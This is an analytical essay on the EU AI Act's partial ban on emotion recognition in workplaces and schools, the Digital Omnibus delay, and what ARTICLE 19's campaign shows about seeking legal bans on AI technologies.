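A call centre may not use webcams or voice analysis to track whether its staff are angry. It may analyse customers' voices for anger or impatience, for instance to help staff cope with difficult callers, but the software may well pick up the employee too, since both are on the same call. The Commission places a similar case outside the ban, that of systems that look for aggressive behaviour in a stadium and also capture the security staff. Its reason is that their main purpose is not to assess employees, and it requires that the operator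 take precautions and the employees suffer no harm. A call centre could presumably make the same argument. It may also analyse its own staff for training purposes if the results never reach the personnel department and don't affect anyone's job. An inspector would then have to find out where the results went, which is much harder than finding out whether the software was running.

A video interview that scores a job applicant's enthusiasm from their face or voice is illegal, because the ban extends to recruitment. The ban probably doesn't cover analysing a transcript of the same interview, since the Commission does not treat the content of written text as biometric data. By the same reasoning, an employer could run sentiment analysis on staff emails but could not infer employees' moods from the way they type. Other rules on recruitment and personal data still apply. The distinction between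 text and biometric data is hard to defend if the harm is a manager monitoring people's feelings. ARTICLE 19's 2021 report listed typed words among the signals that emotion recognition uses, so the law is narrower here than the campaign's definition.

In an online exam, software may track a student's gaze to check whether they are looking at forbidden notes, but it may not infer from the same eye movements that the student is anxious. It is less clear whether the ban covers attention. The Commission says schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' "interest and attention", although attention is not one of the emotions listed in Recital 18. On the Commission's reading, an EU school could not grade pupils' expressions as the school in Hangzhou did. It might still be allowed to use cameras that detect heads resting on desks, as long as the software detected only the posture and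 inferred nothing about the pupil's state of mind.

The ban does not cover a fatigue alarm for a lorry driver, because fatigue is a physical state. An anger detector in the same cab is emotion recognition in a workplace, so it would be banned unless the employer could show that it protects life or health, that nothing less intrusive would work, and that the data are used for no other purpose. In a private car, the same detector would be legal but classed as a high-risk system.

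A border lie detector like iBorderCtrl would also be legal if it met the high-risk requirements. The ban does not cover lie detectors or emotion screening at big events, which the Commission lists among the police uses of emotion recognition. It also does not normally cover software that looks for angry faces in a crowd. A bank may use cameras to infer that a customer is about to commit a robbery, if it has sufficient safeguards and does not track its employees. ARTICLE 19 found Chinese companies selling police something close to this.

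### ARTICLE 19's verdict

ARTICLE 19 responded on 13 March 2024, the day Parliament passed the Act, with a statement headed "AI Act passed in Parliament fails to ban harmful biometric technologies". It welcomed the prohibitions on predictive policing, social scoring and covert manipulation, which it and other groups had long argued for. It was disappointed that the Act did not completely ban emotion recognition, which it called "fundamentally irreconcilable with human rights", and repeated its demand for a total ban. It also complained that the exceptions allowing police to use live facial recognition in public spaces were too wide.

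The statement omits the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. ARTICLE 19 considers every use of emotion recognition a violation of human rights, so it has some reason to judge the law by what it still permits. But the omission makes the result look worse than it was, since the Act outlaws in Europe the kind of classroom system that ARTICLE 19 had criticised in China.

ARTICLE 19 also renewed its objection to letting companies meet the high-risk requirements by following technical standards. It said this delegated too much to organisations that are "not meaningfully structured" to take account of human rights. It asked standards bodies and civil society groups to do more to ground technical decisions in human rights, and urged the Commission to involve civil society in carrying out the Act, including through the Advisory Forum, a new body that would advise the Commission.

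This objection is especially strong for emotion recognition. A committee writing a standard for credit scoring can compare a system's predictions with records of who repaid their loans, but there is no comparable record of what people felt. If the committee accepted agreement with human raters as a substitute, it would be deciding a disputed scientific question that legislators had left open.

### Doubtful science and permitted uses

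The Act's reasoning could be called inconsistent. Recital 44 expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition and lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability among its faults. These faults also apply when a company uses the technology on customers, but the Act's workplace ban doesn't cover that use. The Commission's guidelines cite the review by Barrett and colleagues, which was also ARTICLE 19's main scientific evidence.

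The best reply is that Recital 44 bases the ban on the imbalance of power at work and in education as well as on unreliability. An inaccurate tool does most damage when someone with authority acts on its results and the person being judged can't refuse. A shopper can leave, and a wrong guess may only lead to an irrelevant advertisement. A law can reasonably ban an unreliable product where errors are dangerous and regulate it elsewhere, so the reply works well for shops, games and film recommendations.

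That reasoning does not justify leaving police and border authorities out of the ban. A suspect in custody or a traveller at a border has less freedom to refuse than most employees, and a mistake can cost them their liberty or their right to enter. The wider ban Parliament proposed in 2023 covered both authorities. Governments arguably have more important reasons to use the technology than employers do, but that argument requires some evidence that it helps them catch criminals or detect false claims, and Recital 44 gives grounds to doubt that it does. The Council's resistance in the trilogue explains the omission better than any principle in the Act.

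Another defence is that the high-risk requirements will keep bad systems off the market. If regulators demanded proof that a lie detector recognises lies, perhaps none would pass. The standards will largely determine whether regulators demand that proof.

### The ban in force and the Digital Omnibus

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions. The Forum says the bans became enforceable in August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says the enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026. The dates probably differ because the Act's chapter on penalties took effect a year before the supervisory powers. On the Commission's date, regulators had held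 their powers for only four months by December 2026, and in May that year governments were still designating the authorities that would enforce the bans.

The Commission's report was its first annual review of the prohibitions. It had received 547 responses to a consultation in mid-2025, and just over 10% of them proposed new bans. Many of the suggestions about biometrics would have widened the ban on emotion recognition, and several respondents said it should be illegal in migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for this, because it had no empirical evidence that high-risk status did not protect people's rights enough, but it flagged the issue for further consideration. This was a weak reason, because the high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply and nobody could have gathered evidence of how well they worked.

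Less than two months later, legislators postponed those rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act that has been in force since July 2026, replaced the original deadline of August 2026 with two later ones. Systems listed in Annex III, including emotion recognition, have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I has until 2 August 2028. Legislators justified the delay partly by pointing out that the technical standards the Act depends on were late. ARTICLE 19 had warned in 2021 that such standards take a long time to write.

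Products already on sale may be exempt for longer. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, the Omnibus allows it to keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. A company that launches a mood-reading shop camera in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years, which gives suppliers a reason to launch early.

The duty to inform people has applied since 2 August 2026, as the Omnibus did not postpone it. The Commission confirms that only the separate requirement to mark AI-generated content has a grace period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Until December 2027, the AI Act mainly requires a shop that analyses its customers' moods to notify them, and police investigating a crime may not have to notify people at all. This is close to what the Commission proposed for most uses in 2021.

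ARTICLE 19 opposed the Omnibus before the Commission formally proposed it in November 2025. In a joint statement with EDRi and 125 other organisations, it warned of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history" and asked the Commission to stop reopening its digital laws. On the AI Act, the signatories feared that penalties would be delayed and that suppliers could secretly exempt themselves from the high-risk rules. They did not mention emotion recognition. CADE's *Civil society groups raise concerns over proposed changes to EU AI Act* reports another protest by ARTICLE 19 and more than 40 groups, which singled out biometric identification and education as areas where safeguards matter. The final law partly addressed the objection about secrecy. Suppliers that consider themselves exempt must still register their systems, but with less information.

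The Omnibus also extended Article 5 for the first time, banning AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. EDRi objected that legislators had rushed these bans through when the Act already provided a proper procedure for reviewing the list of banned practices. The Commission had just declined under that procedure to widen the ban on emotion recognition.

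## The lessons ARTICLE 19 drew for groups that seek bans

After Parliament passed the AI Act, ARTICLE 19 (2024) published a guide for groups that want "red lines", its term for legal prohibitions on an AI technology or a use of it. The guide draws on expert meetings and at least eight interviews with civil society organisations in several countries. It mostly covers police use of facial recognition, on which ARTICLE 19 had the most data, and the United States, where San Francisco banned city agencies from using the technology in 2019 and other cities followed. ARTICLE 19 offered the guide as a starting point for debate. It does not review the emotion recognition campaign, and ARTICLE 19 does not appear to have published such a review since.

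The guide recommends that campaigners demand transparency from governments as well as a ban, base their case on more than the technology's defects, consider whether calling for a ban could backfire, decide what kind of ban they want, and decide where it should apply. Most of this advice can be checked against what happened to emotion recognition in the EU.

### Acting before the technology spreads

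ARTICLE 19 found that several bans and moratoriums came only after authorities had used a technology and harmed people with it. By then a government has spent money on the system and is harder to persuade. Governments rarely announce plans to adopt a technology, so ARTICLE 19 wants the law to require public bodies to disclose these plans, give their reasons and consider objections. It also wants them to disclose procurement, including donated equipment and free trials, which can escape the usual scrutiny.

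ARTICLE 19 had followed its own advice on timing in the emotion recognition campaign before writing that advice down. It began the campaign three months before the Commission's proposal, when few European institutions seem to have been using the technology. By 2023, however, Marda and Jakubowska were calling the European market "burgeoning". The early start may have helped with employers and schools, which had invested little in the technology. It made no obvious difference with the police, who kept emotion recognition just as they kept some uses of live facial recognition, a far more established technology.

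Groups that act early also have few victims to cite, a difficulty the guide doesn't discuss. EDRi's *From 'trustworthy AI' to curtailing harmful uses*, a review of the network's own lobbying before the 2021 proposal, concluded that policymakers benefit from specific case studies supplied by groups with local contacts. ARTICLE 19's case studies of emotion recognition in daily use came from China, and its main European example was a research project.

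The demand for transparency has become more important since the Act passed, because police may be able to analyse suspects' emotions without telling them. A duty to publish procurement records would at least reveal which forces had bought the software.

### Inaccuracy and exceptions

Campaigners usually argue that a technology violates human rights, that it gives institutions more power over individuals, or that it doesn't work. ARTICLE 19 warns against relying only on the last argument. Developers can answer it by improving their products, and more accurate facial recognition makes surveillance more effective.

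ARTICLE 19 treats emotion recognition as a special case because it holds that these systems can never work and that their accuracy is therefore "a non-starter". But the scientific evidence supports only a weaker claim, which better evidence could overturn, so the warning applies to emotion recognition too.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) criticises the AI Act on similar grounds. It argues that the Act treats emotion recognition as a problem of detection accuracy, when the mistake is to assume that outward signs correspond to inner states. It says the Act therefore encourages developers to make detection more reliable and permits the technology wherever they can overcome the accuracy objection, and it cites the medical and safety exceptions as examples. These examples are not very convincing, because the exceptions depend on a system's purpose rather than its accuracy,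 and the Act also bases its ban on the imbalance of power at work and in education. Evidence of improvement was also not the reason police kept the technology.

ARTICLE 19 says anyone who asks for an exception should have to show that the interference with rights is lawful, necessary and proportionate, that a ban would harm public safety, and that nothing less intrusive would achieve the same aim. It recalls that in early briefings on the AI Act, members of Parliament kept bringing up missing children and access to healthcare, even when the subject was emotion recognition. Finding one missing child with facial recognition means scanning everyone who passes the camera, and emotion recognition software can't identify the child at all. The healthcare argument is harder to dismiss, and medical reasons became one of the two exceptions to the Act's ban.

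Both exceptions show why ARTICLE 19 wanted such a test. The Council's proposal in the final trilogue, which Henning published, did not define medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines later set a similar test for the safety exception, but each employer has to meet it after the exception has been written, whereas ARTICLE 19 wanted governments to meet it before writing the exception.

### The width of the ban

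ARTICLE 19 sets out several ways to define a ban. A general prohibition based on principles would cover future technologies, but someone has to decide what falls under it, and governments and companies will point to harmless uses. A ban on a type of technology, defined by the data it processes, applies to every user, so border guards couldn't keep using a technology that police are barred from using. A targeted ban on particular uses is easier to explain, and campaigners can try to widen it later, but it may suggest that all other uses are safe.

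In 2021 ARTICLE 19 asked for a total ban on emotion recognition technology, but the EU adopted a targeted one. The targeted ban has the weakness ARTICLE 19 describes, since it does not cover police and border authorities. It also applies only to emotions inferred from biometric data, which leaves out those inferred from written text. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) calls this gap "functional, not absolute", because other provisions may still apply. A total ban would have left the same gap if legislators had limited it to biometric data.

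Some evidence supports making narrow demands. The Act also prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. The Council included this ban in its own trilogue proposal, and *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) lists no exceptions to it. The ban may have been easier to accept because it described a specific practice and had an obvious target, the company Clearview AI. But this is only one case, and governments may have cared less about how companies build databases than about what their police could do with a camera.

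ARTICLE 19 also criticises the Act for having a closed list of prohibitions. Article 5 names particular practices, and only new legislation can add to them, so harmful systems that appear later stay legal until it passes. ARTICLE 19 recommends that campaigners present any such list as one that will evolve. The coalition had wanted an updatable list from the start. Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) proposed criteria for prohibitions and a mechanism for updating them. The November 2021 statement that ARTICLE 19 signed asked for a way to update every risk category, according to Scoop's *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights*. ARTICLE 19 cautions that governments could also use an open list to remove bans that campaigners had struggled to win.

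A closed list offers only limited protection against that. In 2022 New Orleans and Virginia both changed the law to relax their bans on police facial recognition. The EU added to its own list in 2026, once enough governments wanted to, by banning AI that generates sexual deepfakes. France and Spain pushed for that ban, as Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* reports. Who controls the changes probably matters more than whether the list is formally open. The Commission would be the obvious body to manage an open list, but it declined in 2026 to widen the ban on emotion recognition. European Civic Forum already complains in *Packed with loopholes* that the Act leaves too much to the Commission's discretion.

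The final choice is where a ban should apply. ARTICLE 19 calls a red line that ignores the global supply chain "ineffective at best, and misleading at worst". It cites Amazon and Microsoft, which stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to American police without making clear whether this applied elsewhere. In 2023 the coalition asked the EU to stop companies from exporting technologies it had banned, according to Biometric Update. The Act contains no such rule, so a European supplier may sell an emotion recognition system for classrooms abroad even though it can't sell it in the EU. But an export ban would not have affected most of the companies that ARTICLE 19 studied in 2021, because they are Chinese and sell mainly in China.

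### Moratoriums and court cases

ARTICLE 19 prefers a full ban where no safeguard can make a technology acceptable, but it sometimes recommends asking for a moratorium instead. A moratorium gives campaigners time to show the harm and look for alternatives, and it may be easier to propose to a government that stresses innovation or public safety. One campaigner said that calling for a ban can be "the end of the conversation", because officials who intend to use the technology anyway stop listening. Some groups also feared that the call would prompt a permissive law, especially where the state had already invested in the technology. On the launch page for ARTICLE 19's guide, *AI technologies*, governments and civil society are asked to consider biometric recognition "in a responsible and balanced way", a milder request than the total ban on emotion recognition that ARTICLE 19 had demanded again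 in March.

Demanding a ban did not end the conversation in the EU, and Parliament moved towards the coalition's position after hearing its demands. The risk of a permissive law was greater. In a letter published by ENAR as *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (November 2023), the coalition warned the Council that partial prohibitions, including one on emotion recognition, were "likely to legitimise rather than limit" surveillance. Police can now cite a European law that allows them to use emotion recognition under conditions. But the Commission's first draft already allowed this, so the demand for a ban can hardly have caused it.

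A moratorium might not have done better. California's three-year moratorium on biometric surveillance with police body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023. Italy's moratorium on facial recognition in public places, adopted in 2021, exempted judges and prosecutors and let police seek approval case by case. According to EDRi, the European Commission had dropped a reference to a moratorium from its plans by the time it proposed the Act. A moratorium could have lasted until independent tests showed whether emotion recognition worked, which would have suited the scientific objection to it. But it would have fit poorly with ARTICLE 19's other argument, that the technology violates rights even if it works.

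Campaigners can also go to court under existing law. ARTICLE 19's most relevant example is the São Paulo metro, where the operator ViaQuatro used cameras to monitor people's reactions to advertising. ARTICLE 19 describes this as facial recognition, but judging reactions is closer to emotion recognition. A consumer group sued, and the court suspended the system and fined ViaQuatro. The company appealed, lost, and had to pay more. The court did not reject the technology itself, and ViaQuatro can restart the system if passengers give informed consent.

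Court victories tend to be narrow. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against South Wales Police's use of facial recognition partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Clearer rules could presumably fix that problem. ARTICLE 19 warns that losing can do lasting damage, because a court may declare the existing law sufficient and so weaken the case for a ban.

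### Who weakened the ban

In an endnote to its guide, ARTICLE 19 says that Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023 with strong human rights protections, and that lobbying by "big tech" and start-ups then undermined them in the final negotiations. This order of events is wrong for emotion recognition, because the December deal already limited the ban to workplaces and education. Elsewhere in the guide, ARTICLE 19 says more accurately that negotiators weakened the biometric safeguards during the trilogue.

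The endnote's evidence on lobbying is an article by a lobbying watchdog, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), about the Act's rules for general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. The article doesn't mention emotion recognition or biometrics. It describes how the French start-up Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha helped large technology firms weaken the general-purpose AI rules. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and Mistral's main lobbyist was a former French minister for digital affairs.

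Other research by the same watchdog, Corporate Europe Observatory, supports ARTICLE 19 a little more. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) accuses technology companies of sidelining human rights concerns earlier in the process. *Byte by byte* (2023) says that their later targets included the high-risk rules, which are due to cover most emotion recognition outside work and education from December 2027. The watchdog also found that 66% of the meetings members of Parliament held on the Act in 2023 were with corporate interests. This shows that the companies had access, but not that anyone used a meeting to defend emotion recognition.

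The coalition had given a different account during the talks. In an open letter, Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19 and other groups blamed "governments and security industry lobbyists" for the pressure on negotiators. AlgorithmWatch similarly accused member states of putting "extreme pressure" on Parliament to allow systems that claim to recognise asylum seekers' emotions.

Internal documents support this account. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) analyses more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. At a meeting on 29 November 2023, the Danish ambassador wanted any ban to be "proportionate" and limited to cases where people might suffer discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar position, and all were "generally critical" of extending prohibitions to law enforcement.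 The journalists conclude that police and border authorities are allowed to use emotion recognition partly because France and other governments lobbied for it.

The timing of the final talks also suggests that big technology companies and start-ups were not the main obstacle to the bans. If they had been, the dispute over the bans would probably have been harder to separate from the one over general-purpose AI. Henning reports that negotiators seem to have agreed on general-purpose AI after their first sitting, while the bans and the exemptions for security forces caused more argument. An official told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators did not reach the bans until six in the morning, when they were already exhausted.

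Governments' wish to keep the technology for their police is therefore a much better explanation than lobbying by Big Tech. Industry may still have played a part, since security companies sell to police, and France warned in November 2023 that companies might relocate if the law did not allow wider use. Other campaigners might respond to corporate lobbying by seeking limits on lobbyists' access to officials, but to overcome opposition from governments they need allies in national capitals before the Council settles its position. In October 2023 the European AI & Society Fund (2023), which supports civil society work on AI, advised other funders to keep campaigners active during the trilogue so that negotiators did not weaken Parliament's gains. This advice came ten months after the Council had adopted a position without a ban on emotion recognition.

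### Work after adoption

ARTICLE 19 counts the AI Act as a case in which even the most robust and coordinated advocacy "has not resulted in red lines". This is too harsh, because its own definition of red lines includes prohibitions on particular uses, which the Act contains. Iwańska and colleagues, who wrote their study for the Fund, call Article 5 "a major win for civil society advocacy" but say its exceptions are far-reaching. They regret that the ban on emotion recognition leaves out migration and law enforcement, where they say the risks are arguably gravest. In Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance*, Jakubowska says that the Act legitimises what it permits but also accepts the principle of banning some AI systems, which industry and conservative politicians had resisted.

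Her side of the movement treated the Act's adoption as the start of another round of lobbying. In AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, a joint statement, the coalition speaks of getting as many wins as possible from implementation. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) lists more than a dozen opportunities, such as influencing the Commission's guidelines, pressing governments for stricter national laws and filing complaints. It concentrates on facial recognition and leaves emotion recognition for a later section.

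Iwańska and colleagues advised campaigners to collect examples of real systems that each prohibition should cover. The coalition sent the Commission its evidence in June 2024. EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* complained that the public consultation on the Commission's guidelines lasted only four weeks, but said that the final text generally put fundamental rights first. The guidelines interpret the emotion recognition ban broadly and its exceptions narrowly, as campaigners had wanted. It is unclear how much of this the campaigners caused. The guidelines are also not binding, so the gain is less secure than an amendment to the Act would have been.

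Complaints and lawsuits will be harder. Iwańska and colleagues give the example of Polish border guards who use a polygraph from an American company with a representative in Ireland. Irish regulators would supervise the supplier, and Polish regulators would supervise the border guards. If the EU's border agency Frontex used such a device, the EDPS, which recommended a ban on emotion recognition in 2021, would be the supervisor. Iwańska and colleagues also note that a system the AI Act permits may still break data protection or discrimination law. They ask funders to pay for test cases, research and coordination, because campaigners will need legal and technical skills that many groups lack.

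Regulators also have to be willing to act. In March 2025 Hungary changed its law to allow live facial recognition against protesters, including people attending Budapest Pride. EDRi says that this violates the AI Act and that EU lawmakers did not intervene.

### Whether demanding a total ban helped

A demand for a total ban may have made a partial one look moderate. The coalition asked for full bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing and software that sorts people by their bodily features, and it got partial bans on all three. This outcome is consistent with an ambitious demand pulling legislators part of the way, but also with governments agreeing to prohibitions except where these restricted their police.

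EDRi reports that several Commission staff said, publicly and privately, that Article 5 would not exist without civil society. However, EDRi is an interested party and the officials are unnamed. Their statements also concern the wider campaign against biometric surveillance, and the Commission's 2021 list of prohibitions did not include emotion recognition. Other groups claim some of the credit too. ECNL's *Integrating civic space safeguards in technology regulation in the EU* says that the organisation contributed to the prohibitions, and Reclaim Your Face says that it influenced the negotiations even though its petition for a ban on biometric mass surveillance fell short of a million signatures.

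Members of Parliament did not hear a consistent demand either. In a 2022 open letter that ARTICLE 19 published, 53 organisations called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance but asked only for "properly addressing the risks of emotion recognition". If a radical demand made the partial ban seem reasonable, the data protection authorities' demand may have done more than ARTICLE 19's, since the authorities had official standing and wanted a ban with only narrow exceptions.

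Parliament's internal drafts from April 2022 to May 2023 could provide better evidence. They might show when the four settings first appeared and whether members chose them as a compromise with supporters of a total ban or took them from the list of high-risk areas. Researchers could also ask the rapporteurs and their staff. The Council's minutes would need to show why governments accepted a ban for employers and schools that they had left out of their 2022 position. If governments offered it to avoid Parliament's wider ban, then asking for more helped at that stage, and ARTICLE 19's share of the credit would depend on how far its demand had shaped Parliament's text.
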